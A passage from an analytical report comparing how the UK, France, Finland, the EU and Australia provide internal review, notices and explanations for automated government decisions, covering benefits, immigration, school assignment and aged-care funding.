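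In a more recent case, the High Court considered deductions that DWP makes before the claimant can object. Inside Housing's *DWP’s direct payments to landlords from Universal Credit ‘unlawful’, High Court rules* describes a tenant who learned from his journal in March 2024 that DWP would pay his whole housing payment, and part of his other benefit, to his housing association. The landlord knew he was in a genuine dispute about the rent. DWP's guidance treated social landlords as "trusted partners" whose requests staff could grant without investigation. The tenant could ask for a review only afterwards, and the review could take 50 days or more. The court held that the process was unfair because DWP had not heard from him first. Like the Sixth Circuit's 2019 ruling on Michigan, the judgment treats a later review as a poor substitute for asking the person before taking the money.

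### Immigration: review in place of an appeal

Ministers gave similar reasons for the 2014 Act and for mandatory reconsideration, but the Act went further by removing appeal rights. Theresa May, then home secretary, told parliament that the bill would cut the kinds of immigration decision that applicants could appeal against from 17 to four. Under the final Act, people could appeal mainly when the Home Office refused an asylum or human rights claim. For most other refusals the government offered administrative review, which it said would correct simple casework errors in 28 days, faster and more cheaply than a tribunal.

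An applicant pays £80, which she gets back if the review succeeds. Another Home Office official then checks the file for a casework error, such as a miscounted bank balance or a document the first official overlooked. There is no hearing, and the applicant generally can't add evidence. Administrative review is therefore narrower than mandatory reconsideration, where the official makes a new decision and accepts new information.

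In 2012–13, about 49% of appeals by people applying to stay in the UK for work or study succeeded. *A Different Tale of Judicial Power* (2019), by the legal scholars Robert Thomas and Joe Tomlinson, compares this with administrative reviews of decisions made in the UK. About 8% of those reviews succeeded in 2015–16, and 3.4% the year after. These figures all concern decisions by human caseworkers.

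The cautions about PIP apply here too. The tribunal could consider human rights arguments, which administrative review does not cover, and the appellants may have had stronger cases than the people who paid £80 for a review. But the Home Office's own sampling before the Act suggested that casework errors explained about 60% of successful appeals. If roughly half of appeals succeeded, about three in ten appeals involved errors that administrative review was supposed to catch. The rates of 8% and 3.4% are far lower. Better first decisions could explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to have improved enough in so short a time to explain all of it.

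David Bolt, the independent inspector of borders and immigration, published his findings on the new process in 2016. He saw significant room for improvement in how well reviewers found and corrected errors and in how they explained the results to applicants. He also thought the Home Office had not yet shown that the process was an efficient, effective and cheaper replacement for appeals. A re-inspection the following year found progress, although the success rate was falling at the time.

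Thomas and Tomlinson acknowledged faults in the old system. Immigration appeals had become slow, formal and expensive, and a simple mistake about a bank statement doesn't need a judge. They objected to replacing the tribunal with a review that lacked its independence and hearings while the agency's first decisions remained poor. Their objection seems right. The case for a quick internal check is strongest when an appeal is still available afterwards, because a reviewer who misses an obvious error must then expect a judge to find it.

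An applicant whose administrative review fails can usually challenge the decision only through judicial review. Between April and June 2026, judges considered about 1,200 applications for judicial review in immigration cases and let 14% proceed to a full hearing. In the same period they decided 34 cases at full hearings, and the applicant won 47% of them. These figures cover many kinds of immigration decision, and the Home Office settles some cases before a hearing, but few applicants can expect a judge to look closely at their refusal.

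### The EU Settlement Scheme

Because Britain was leaving the European Union, EU citizens already living there had to apply to the EU Settlement Scheme, which opened fully in March 2019, if they wanted to stay. Applicants with five years' continuous residence could get permanent settled status, and those with less could get temporary pre-settled status.

An applicant gives her national insurance number, and the system searches tax and benefit records for evidence that she lived in the country. If it finds five years of residence, she needs no further proof. If it finds gaps, she can send in payslips, bills or letters, or accept the lower, pre-settled status. The records contain little about people who worked informally, studied or raised children without claiming benefits. A Home Office caseworker makes the final decision, so the computer alone does not refuse anyone. But an applicant may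 accept pre-settled status because she takes the computer's result as proof that she has not lived in the country long enough.

At first, applicants who disputed a decision could only apply again, seek judicial review or ask for an administrative review. Administrative review was on better terms than in other immigration cases because applicants could send new evidence. Early figures that the Home Office released under freedom of information law show that close to 90% of reviews succeeded. This was much higher than the rate for work visas, probably because of the new evidence rather than more generous reviewers, since a few payslips could fill the gap that the automated check had left.

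For applications from 31 January 2020, the government added a right of appeal to the tribunal, as its withdrawal agreement with the EU required. Applicants could still have a quick internal administrative review first and appeal if the review failed. The government withdrew the review for decisions made from 5 October 2023, reasoning that the agreement required only an appeal and that other applicants did not normally get both.

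The change took the cheaper remedy away from people whose main problem was often a missing document, even if the argument for it is neat. In April to June 2026, the tribunal took 48 weeks on average to finish an appeal in the European free movement category, which includes disputes about the scheme, and allowed 26% of the appeals it decided. Of all immigration cases that ended in those months, the tribunal struck out 17% because the appellant had not paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier. A person with the right payslips may do better to apply again, if the Home Office accepts her reasons for missing the scheme's June 2021 deadline.

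## France and Finland: automation allowed only with human review

In France and Finland, an agency may let a computer refuse someone on its own only if that person can then ask an official to reconsider the case. Both countries put this condition in a general law that covers most agencies. Britain's cuts to immigration appeals and reviews, by contrast, applied whether or not a computer had helped to make the decision.

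### France lifts its ban

France banned fully automated administrative decisions in its 1978 data protection act, Informatique et Libertés. Senators feared that computers would give automatic answers in cases that needed nuance. In 2018 the government proposed an exception, arguing that nobody needs an official to check an income tax calculation and that agencies make many such decisions in bulk under precise rules. This history comes from *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the independent authority that defends people in their dealings with public services.

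Opponents challenged the bill before France's constitutional court. They argued that an agency relying only on an algorithm gives up its power to judge individual situations, and that with a self-learning system it may not even know which rules it has applied. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the exception. The judges reasoned that an agency keeps its power if it sets the criteria beforehand and the program applies only existing law. They also relied on four safeguards, which now belong to the regime of article 47 of the act:

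- The decision notice must say that the agency used an algorithm, and the agency must describe its main features to anyone affected who asks.
- The person must be able to ask the agency for internal review, and the official who decides the review may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The program may not process sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or union membership.
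- The agency must control the program well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case.

The judges drew two further limits from these conditions. If a legally protected secret prevents an agency from disclosing how an algorithm works, the agency can't use that algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. The Dutch court in the AERIUS case had asked for similar openness a year earlier. An agency also can't base a decision solely on a system that can rewrite its own rules without the agency's control and approval. It could still use machine learning if it trained a model, froze it and approved each new version, but it would have to explain the result to the person affected.

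The rule on internal review bars an official from simply rerunning the program on a person's file, because that would be relying on the algorithm alone. The judges didn't say how much more the official has to do, and a quick look at the file might satisfy the wording. If the person goes to court, the judge can order the agency to disclose the algorithm's features.

The Défenseur des droits points out that the list of sensitive data leaves out sex, family situation and poverty, which French discrimination law protects. The list also omits nationality, which raised parents' scores in the Dutch risk model, although an agency that used nationality might indirectly reveal ethnic origin.

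### What a person may ask

The duty to mention the algorithm is older than the exception. It comes from a 2016 law on digital government and applies whenever an algorithm contributes to an individual decision, even if an official makes the final decision. Under the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), the notice must state the purpose of the processing and tell people that they can ask for the program's rules and main features. It must also explain how to make that request and how to approach the commission on access to administrative documents (Cada) if the agency doesn't cooperate.

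Someone who asks is entitled to four kinds of information in a form she can understand:

- how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way;
- the data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters it applied to her and, where relevant, their weights;
- the operations it carried out.

These answers would have shown Dana that the program had counted her insurer's $900 as income, and she could have explained it in one sentence.

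For fully automated decisions, the agency also has to explain how it handled the individual case. That duty came from the bill's rapporteur, Forteza (2018), who wanted *Amendement n° CL237* to make clear what controlling an algorithm involves. An agency that can't give such an explanation shouldn't rely on the program alone to make decisions.

However, the person has to notice the mention, write to the agency and perhaps turn to Cada, whose opinions the agency can ignore. She may then need a court order just to see the information. The usual time limit for challenging a decision in court is two months, so she may have to begin her case before she knows what went wrong.

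Some requests fail entirely because the information is secret. The national family benefits fund, the Cnaf, uses risk scores to choose which recipients to check for errors and fraud. According to the Défenseur, Cada refused to order disclosure of the current model because people could use it to avoid checks, but it supported releasing the variables from models no longer in use. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) was still contesting the fund's algorithm in a February 2026 filing. By then the fund had published the source code of a new version, but the challengers were waiting for the variables and weights of an earlier one. The fund has a reasonable case for hiding a fraud model it still uses, but disclosing a retired one seems less harmful.

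### The nullity rule

Since 1 July 2020, French law has made a decision void if it fails to mention that an algorithm was used, but only if the decision was fully automated. The duty to include this mention also covers decisions based partly on an algorithm. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10*, the government explained that it considered the mention an essential guarantee only for decisions based solely on an algorithm, in line with article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

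Agencies don't seem to have feared the rule much, though it sounds severe. A member of parliament complained in a written question to the Assemblée nationale that family benefits decisions still appeared to lack the required mention after the rule took effect. Applying the rule strictly could then have voided a great many decisions at once, including ones that awarded money.

Rulings that annul a decision because the mention was missing are hard to find. In a case against the city of Lyon, the Tribunal du stationnement payant, which hears disputes over parking charges, held that a missing mention affected neither the procedure behind the payment notice nor the validity of the debt. The case number suggests that the dispute began in 2018, before nullity applied, so the ruling is probably a poor guide to how a court would treat a fully automated decision today.

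People might not use the rule, for practical reasons. Someone whose decision doesn't mention an algorithm may not suspect that one was used, so the agencies that hide their use of algorithms best are the safest from challenge. A person who does find out will usually have a better argument, that the result is wrong. Winning on the missing mention alone might also gain her little, because the agency could issue the same refusal again with the mention added.

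*L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) argues from an empirical study that the wider right to information is ineffective. Agencies with at least 50 staff must also publish the rules of their main algorithms, but there is no penalty for failing to do so, and the Défenseur cites observers who regard the duty as a dead letter.

### What the Défenseur des droits found

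Most people who complain to the authority complain about a result rather than an algorithm, since they can't see how the agency reached it. One complaint exposed a fault in Affelnet, the system that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools. Affelnet awards points for criteria such as grades and the family's order of preference. The law provides for an education official, assisted by a commission, to make the assignment.

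In 2021 Affelnet refused one girl every school she had chosen. Her grades were good, so her parents asked for the information behind the decision. Her score sheet showed zero for academic results. The education authority then corrected what the Défenseur called a gross administrative error. The authority said a zero could mean that a pupil had been absent or exempt, but it had not checked which applied to her, and it gave the Défenseur no evidence that the commission had considered her case. The Défenseur concluded that the decision had been fully automated and suspected that many others were too.

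The parents won because they saw the data. If the education authority had told them only that a commission had examined the assignment, they would have had little reason to look for a zero. The correction helped only their daughter, as in most of the individual cases from Australia and the Netherlands.

Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, raises a similar doubt on a larger scale. Universities rank their own applicants, often with a tool supplied by the ministry, and a committee is supposed to assess each file. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC* (2020), on a challenge from a students' union, accepted this arrangement on the understanding that no university would decide by algorithm alone. But the law degree at Paris I received 14,777 applications in 2018, and committees had about a month, which meant almost 500 files a day, weekends included.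 A senator said that at another Paris university the algorithm's first ranking had eliminated a large share of applicants.

French law exempts these university rankings from some of the disclosure rules to keep the committees' deliberations secret. If a committee only approves the algorithm's list, there is no deliberation to keep secret, and the decision probably fails the 2018 conditions.

The Défenseur was much less worried about human review on appeal and made no particular observations about it, reasoning that appeals aren't a mass process and already come with legal guarantees. British experience suggests more caution, since DWP handles reconsiderations in bulk and once expected its staff to uphold most original decisions. France's constitutional judges relied on internal review when they allowed automation, so it would be useful to know how often French reviewers change an automated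 result, and why.

### Finland's problem of who is responsible

Finland reached a similar rule from a different starting point. Its tax administration and its social insurance institution, Kela, were already making automated decisions, but no general law permitted them. The Finnish constitution requires public power to be based on an act of parliament. It also makes officials answerable for the legality of their official acts, which is difficult to apply to a decision that no official made.

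Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, raised these problems in 2018 and 2019, when the government wanted to authorise automated decisions at the immigration service. The committee pressed for general legislation instead of separate clauses for each agency. In November 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, one of the officials who supervise Finnish authorities, criticised the tax administration's automated assessments on similar grounds, finding that the law didn't clearly authorise them and that it was unclear who was responsible for the decisions.

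In *Pintarich*, there was no decision because no person had reached a conclusion. The Finnish critics didn't deny that a computer's output was a decision with legal force, which is why they objected that nobody had taken responsibility for it.

### What chapter 8b requires

According to the pension insurer Varma's *Automated decision-making*, Finland's parliament passed the general law on automated decisions on 23 February 2023, and it took effect on 1 May, with 18 months for agencies to adapt older systems. The law added chapter 8b to the Administrative Procedure Act. Hirvonen (2022), a doctoral researcher in law, outlined the chapter's three sections while the law was still a bill.

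Under the chapter, an agency may automate a case only if the case needs no individual judgement or someone has already exercised that judgement. For example, an official could assess whether a person's circumstances are exceptional and leave the program to calculate the amount and issue the decision. The chapter covers only programs that follow rules written in advance, so a model that learned its criteria from past decisions could not decide a case.

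Dana's refusal would not qualify for automation, because a program can't judge whether refusing her would be unreasonable. The program could approve an applicant whose income was below the limit, but it would have to send Dana's file to a person. *Automated decision-making*, from Finland's Legal Register Centre, says that a matter goes to a human if it doesn't meet the conditions for automation.

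The next safeguard is a free request for internal review, which has had some influence on other laws. In August 2022 the interior ministry wanted the immigration service to handle simple matters automatically, so its draft gave applicants a free review of those decisions (IEU Monitoring 2022). Charging a fee for review, as Britain's Home Office does, is a particularly bad idea after an automated refusal, because the applicant would have to pay for a human decision after the agency had saved money by not providing one.

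An official has to decide the review. Special legislation has since created an exception for Finnish Customs. Since January 2024, it has been able to use a program to grant certain review requests, such as those that contain new evidence, but a customs official must issue any decision that rejects a request or departs from it. This seems sensible, because people who get what they asked for rarely need a human. But if a program grants the same request hundreds of times, officials may never ask why the original decisions were wrong.

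The agency must also state in the decision that it was automated. The Legal Register Centre tells people how to request a review of a negative decision, and a separate deployment decision explains why the agency automates that type of case and under which laws. The deployment decision partly answers the constitutional complaint. Although no official has looked at the individual case, the agency has had to justify automating cases of that type, and critics can examine its reasons.

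Someone who loses the review can appeal to an administrative court. Where the law provides for a review, people can't skip it, so Finland has a compulsory first step like Britain's, with the same risk that people drop out before they appeal. The University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens* describes research by Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko, who read all the statements submitted while officials were drafting the law. They found that the drafting overlooked ordinary citizens, who end up as quality controllers for the agencies. That is a fair criticism of any system that depends on complaints, because the people who find the errors aren't paid for it.

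### The two laws compared

| | France (article 47) | Finland (chapter 8b) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of automation | Individual decisions under criteria set in advance, without sensitive data | Cases that need no individual judgement, or where a person has already exercised it |
| Learning systems | Not as the sole basis, if they can change their rules without approval | Excluded, because programs must follow prewritten rules |
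| Notice | Mentions the algorithm, its purpose and the right to ask for more | States that the decision was automated |
| If the notice omits this | A fully automated decision is void | No equivalent rule in the chapter |
| Internal review | The official may not rely on the algorithm alone | Free, and an official decides it, subject to special laws |
| Next step | Administrative court, which can demand the algorithm's features | Administrative court, after the review |

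The two countries differ mainly in which decisions they let a program make. French judges accepted that a program may assess a person's situation under preset criteria, whereas a Finnish agency must first ask whether the case calls for judgement. The Finnish test should prevent more errors, since it keeps cases like Dana's away from the program and doesn't depend on her to object. However, it leaves a good deal to the agency, which decides in advance which kinds of case are simple and may misjudge them, as Robodebt's designers did when they thought that dividing by 26 was simple.

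France gives people better tools than Finland does when a decision is wrong. The four kinds of information available in France could reveal a bad data source or a misread rule, which Finland's notice alone would not. But the French rules depend heavily on people making requests and filing lawsuits, and the nullity rule has had little visible effect. Including the data in every French notice would probably help more than the threat of voiding the decision.

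French law normally lets people go to court without first asking the agency for a review, although it requires that review in some fields, including many benefits disputes. Direct access means fewer people give up before reaching a judge, but a court case is a more daunting way to correct a missing grade than a letter to the school authority.

### When an official approves the computer's draft

Agencies can avoid the safeguards in both laws by having an official handle the decision. Finland's patent and registration office, PRH, explains that when its system prepares a draft decision and an officer then handles it, this isn't automated decision-making under the act. The chapter's free review and notice don't apply to such a case, though the person may have a right to review under other legislation. If an official had opened Dana's file and approved the draft after five seconds, the decision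 would be just as wrong, and Dana would get no notice that a program had written it.

The Finnish line has the advantage of being easy to apply. The officer who approves a draft also takes responsibility for it, which may encourage her to read it properly. But responsibility can also lead officials to defer to an algorithm. The French report cites the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, who argues that they may do so because they have to justify departing from it but not agreeing with it.

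French law protects the person better in this situation, at least on paper. The agency must still mention the algorithm and give the four kinds of information on request, and according to the Défenseur, a human must still take part in deciding an internal appeal. The person loses the nullity rule, the ban on sensitive data and the more detailed explanation in article 47. Dana could therefore still find out about the $900 if the agency obeyed its duty to inform her, which carries no real penalty.

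The Défenseur doesn't count pressing "validate" without checking as human involvement. It wants binding criteria, such as requiring the official to do the same task separately and choose between the two results when they differ. This would work for a school assignment with a suspicious zero, but it would eliminate most of the time savings the agency hoped for. It also wouldn't have helped the Dutch parents, because the officials and computers in their cases applied the same bad rule.

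Under a second proposal, which the report takes from the scholar Liane Huttner, the law would treat a decision as fully automated if the system's output was clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision, whoever signed it. That test would cover Dana's refusal and probably many of PRH's drafts. It is more convincing than measuring how hard an official thought about a file, because a person outside the agency can almost never prove that.

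Article 47 forbids fully automated decisions based on disability and health data, which appear throughout French social services. The allowance that compensates people for the costs of a disability counts as partly automated today. If the program's calculation is complete enough to be the decision, the agency would have to put real human judgement back into every case or stop using the program. The Défenseur has asked for clearer European guidance on what counts as sensitive data, and for a fresh look at whether the ban is the right protection against discrimination.

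## Data protection law: a right to human intervention in Britain and the European Union

France and Finland wrote their own conditions for automated decisions, but EU law had already limited what they could allow. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them, as refusing a benefit does, or affects them to a similar degree. Britain kept the article when it left the EU, then replaced it with looser rules on 5 February 2026.

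### What article 22 requires

Under the article's three exceptions, an organisation may let a computer decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that Europe's data protection regulators read the rest of the article as a prohibition. On that reading, an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects.

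Under article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Government agencies usually rely instead on the exception for decisions that a law authorises, where the GDPR requires only that the law contain suitable measures to protect the person. The regulation's preamble lists human intervention as one such measure, but each country writes its own measures, such as France's article 47 and Finland's free review. If a computer program refuses someone a benefit, she will therefore usually get a human reviewer through national law.

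### How this differs from internal review

If Dana lived in a country under the GDPR, the duty to provide human intervention would fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use her data. That could be a ministry, a bank or a taxi app company. Her request would be free, whereas applicants for administrative review at Britain's Home Office have to pay. But she could use the right only if no human had played a meaningful part in refusing her, while internal review normally covers decisions by officials too.

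The reviewer's task is also vaguer under Article 22(3). A Dutch official who receives an objection must reconsider the whole decision, and a British one can change any part of it, but the article doesn't set a standard for the intervention. It also doesn't require the agency to keep paying during the review or name a tribunal for a person who still disagrees. Dana could complain to the data protection regulator or sue over a breach of her data rights, but the regulator can't award her a housing supplement, so she would need the ordinary appeal for that.

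A regulator can, however, act for many people at once. Complaints from 171 French Uber drivers led the Dutch data protection authority to fine the company €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. The company has appealed. It says that people now take part in such decisions and that drivers can challenge them, as Biçer (2026) reported in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*. The fine came in August 2026 for events between 2018 and 2022, too late to help drivers who needed the income when they lost access to their accounts.

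### Britain's old rule and its replacement

Section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 was Britain's safeguard for automated decisions required or authorised by law, so it applied mainly to public bodies. The agency had to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that a computer alone had decided their case. The person then had a month to ask the agency to reconsider or to make a new decision with a human involved.

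The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* repealed this and put articles 22A to 22D in place of article 22. A controller may now make significant decisions by computer alone on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, which a computer may use only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or a law is the basis and there is a substantial public interest. In every case the controller must have four safeguards, which

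- give the person information about the decisions;
- let her make representations about them;
- let her obtain human intervention from the controller;
- let her contest them.

The Act leaves most of the practical detail to regulations and to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). On 31 March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), including *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026).

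| | Section 14 | Article 22C | ICO's draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the person | In writing, as soon as reasonably practicable | "Information about decisions", with no form or time | An explanation of her own case, with her options given alongside the decision |
| Her time to ask | One month | No limit | No limit |
| Time to answer | One month, or up to three for complex requests | Not stated | One month, or up to three for complex or repeated requests |
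| Who reviews | A human at the agency | A human at the controller | Someone with the authority, training and discretion to change the result |

The new law is better for people who find out late, because it sets no deadline for requesting human intervention. That would have helped many of the people Michigan's system accused of fraud. But under section 14, people learned from a written notice that there was a decision they could question, and article 22C is much less definite about notice.

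The ICO's draft would restore most of it. The organisation would have to explain the particular decision rather than repeat its general privacy notice. In a loan case, the person might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system found. The ICO also wants the explanation to cover which factors counted, whether another organisation's data influenced the result, and how to challenge it.

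The ICO says a reviewer should have all the data that the system used and consider any new evidence from the person, which is more than Home Office reviewers normally do with visa refusals. The reviewer should also understand the system's limitations and record the review. Random spot checks by the organisation don't count, because the person affected has to be able to start the review. If reviewers regularly change results, the organisation may need to fix the system as well as the individual decisions. The ICO uses "should" for the qualities it expects of a reviewer and reserves "must" for legal duties.

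The guidance on automated decisions was still a draft late in 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and a new body, the Information Commission, replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026).

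Under their own version of the rules, the police can withhold all four safeguards where this is necessary, for instance to protect an investigation or public security, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The person doesn't have to request this review, so nobody misses it by failing to ask. However, she may never know that it happened, and she can't supply information the computer lacked.

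### Clarification or a weaker right

Baroness Jones, the minister who presented the bill in the House of Lords, said it would allow responsible and safe use of automated decisions and set out the existing safeguards more clearly. She also said it was meant to ensure meaningful human involvement, so that a machine would not decide people's futures. In its impact assessment, the government accepted that more automation could lead to discrimination and relied on the stricter rule for sensitive data to reduce it.

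A reasonable argument for the new approach is that the old article made an organisation find an exception before it could automate, but having an exception did little to show whether people could get mistakes corrected. Inside Privacy (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the change, from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The change may also matter less for government than for companies, because the law already authorised large automated systems such as Universal Credit.

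The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its evidence to MPs that ministers were presenting a substantial reduction in protection as a clarification. It was right, because under the new articles an agency can usually make a decision without meaningful human involvement as long as it provides the safeguards. The charity also doubted that the rule on sensitive data would prevent discrimination. It pointed to two systems that did harm without needing such data: the algorithm that lowered disadvantaged pupils' A-level results in 2020, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that drew on records such as water bills.

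The charity feared that agencies' notices would be generic and published in an obscure part of a website. It asked parliament to add requirements for a time limit and a personal explanation to the Act, but parliament added neither. The ICO's draft guidance addresses much of this concern, though guidance is easier to ignore or rewrite than a statute.

Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement and as a significant decision. The charity gives the example of a computer that suspends someone's Universal Credit because it predicts fraud, which a minister could declare too provisional to be significant. The charity goes too far in complaining that this would happen without parliamentary scrutiny, since both houses must approve such regulations, though they can't amend them. The Act sets no minimum standard for the reviewer. In opposition, Baroness Jones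 tabled an amendment to an earlier bill that would have required reviewers to have competence, training, authority to alter the decision and an understanding of the data.

A right to challenge a decision also protects only the people who use it, whereas a prohibition, if someone enforces it, also protects people who don't complain. More than half of the people refused Personal Independence Payment never asked for a reconsideration.

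### When a score is already the decision

Many agencies and companies use a program to produce a score that a person or another organisation then acts on. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after seeing her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

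The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the evidence, too low a score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain the lender's decision.

An agency can't avoid article 22 by dividing the work between a scoring program and an official who follows it. However, the *SCHUFA* ruling probably wouldn't have covered the Dutch childcare risk model. A high score there led to a check, and officials then refused or reclaimed the benefit because of the all-or-nothing rule. The parents' lawyers would have had to show that being selected for a check was itself a significant effect. The argument is much stronger if a score leads directly to a suspended payment,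 as in the Public Law Project's example. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but don't have to follow it, because the ruling came after Brexit.

### What explanation is owed

When article 22 applies, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the same court decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The credit company gave little explanation.

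The court required the company to explain, in a form that a layperson can understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026) explains that a formula isn't enough, because a complex description of an algorithm is neither concise nor comprehensible. The judges suggested that a company could say how far different data would have changed the result. For Dana, that might be one line saying that without the $900 deposit her income would have been below the limit, which would have let her see the mistake at once.

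The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. This goes further than the Australian case in which the electoral commission kept its source code from a voter who had asked for it, but not as far as the French rule that an agency can't let an algorithm decide alone if the agency can't disclose how it works. An Austrian court applied the ruling that May and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, according to Rijo.

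### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system, in fields the Act lists, including public benefits, education, credit and immigration. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person affected believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

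The most useful feature of article 86 is that it applies even when a human made the decision. If an official properly considers a risk score, the case falls outside article 22, but the person affected can still ask what the score contributed. Article 86 gives her no right to human intervention or to contest the result, so the explanation is mainly useful for supporting an internal review or appeal.

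The Act also leaves out most of the systems behind the failures in Australia and Michigan. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which describes Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees quite well. The Dutch risk model, which learned from data, would probably have been covered.

It is now less clear when article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems in the listed fields to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies and isn't one of those duties, so on its face it already applies. But an agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the postponed rules begin, so someone who needs an explanation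 before then would be safer relying on the GDPR or national law.

### A human step that takes the case outside the right

Except for article 86, all these protections apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. If an official played a meaningful part in the first decision, the person has no data protection right to a notice, a second look or an explanation of the logic. The agency itself judges whether the official's part was meaningful, before the person knows there is anything to dispute. Whether or not it does this carefully, its decision letter may not mention a computer.

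The formal threshold for human involvement is demanding. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says that the human should review the decision before it takes effect, weigh the relevant data, understand the system, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. Designing the program or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. Michigan's examiners would have failed this test wherever the logic trees determined the result. A Finnish officer who approved a draft after five seconds would also fail it, even though the case wouldn't be treated as automated under Finland's act.

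Organisations seem to interpret the test in their own favour. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as support for human decisions, but the evidence suggested that often no human had a meaningful part in those decisions, according to Inside Privacy. The employers had volunteered to take part, so practice elsewhere may be worse. Government agencies may behave differently, but they have the same incentive, since calling a system "support" removes the duty to provide all four safeguards.

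In the same Act, Parliament set a much lower threshold of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. The rules would therefore not apply if an officer could have intervened but never did, an outcome the ordinary test is meant to prevent.

The ICO's draft also says that a system makes a "decision" only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not when it applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An agency could use this gap to argue that refusing everyone whose income is above $1,500 is such a rule, so Dana's refusal is not a decision. The better answer is that the program first had to work out her income, which is where it went wrong. The ICO also lists the refusal of a benefit among significant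 decisions, but its benefits example involves profiling, so it doesn't settle the matter. The final guidance could settle it by adding a plain calculation, like the monthly one for Universal Credit, to its examples.

The approach in *SCHUFA* would make a token human step easier to prove, because an agency can count how often officials follow a program's result and a court can ask for that figure. Agreement in nearly every case doesn't prove inattention, since a conscientious official would have little to change if the program were accurate. But it would be a good reason to make the agency show its records of what the officials did.

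## Australia's aged-care algorithm: review when nobody may override the result

Under British and EU data protection law, a decision can count as automated even if a person worked on the case, if that person had no real power to change the result. Decisions about home care for older Australians fit this description. Since November 2025, assessors have interviewed applicants and entered their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. Two computer programs then set how much care the government will fund and the applicant's priority. Assessors can't change either result, even if they think it is clinically wrong.

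An applicant who disagrees can ask the health department for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal. Both can change a decision that rests on a wrong answer. The wording of the law suggests they can't change one that follows properly from the right answers, but this isn't certain.

### From the interview to a funding level

The interview covers a person's physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. The questionnaire combines 11 separately validated tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. The first program turns the answers into one of the eight levels of Support at Home, the government's home-care scheme. Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 A$78,106. If the program places a person one level too low, she loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The second program assigns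 a priority category, which affects how long she waits for a place.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the classification program as a rules-based algorithm, so two people with the same answers should get the same level. Whether that level is right depends on how the designers wrote the rules. The best way to set them would have been to assess many people, see how much care they turned out to need, and check whether that care produced good results. The Hindustan Times article points out that there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need.

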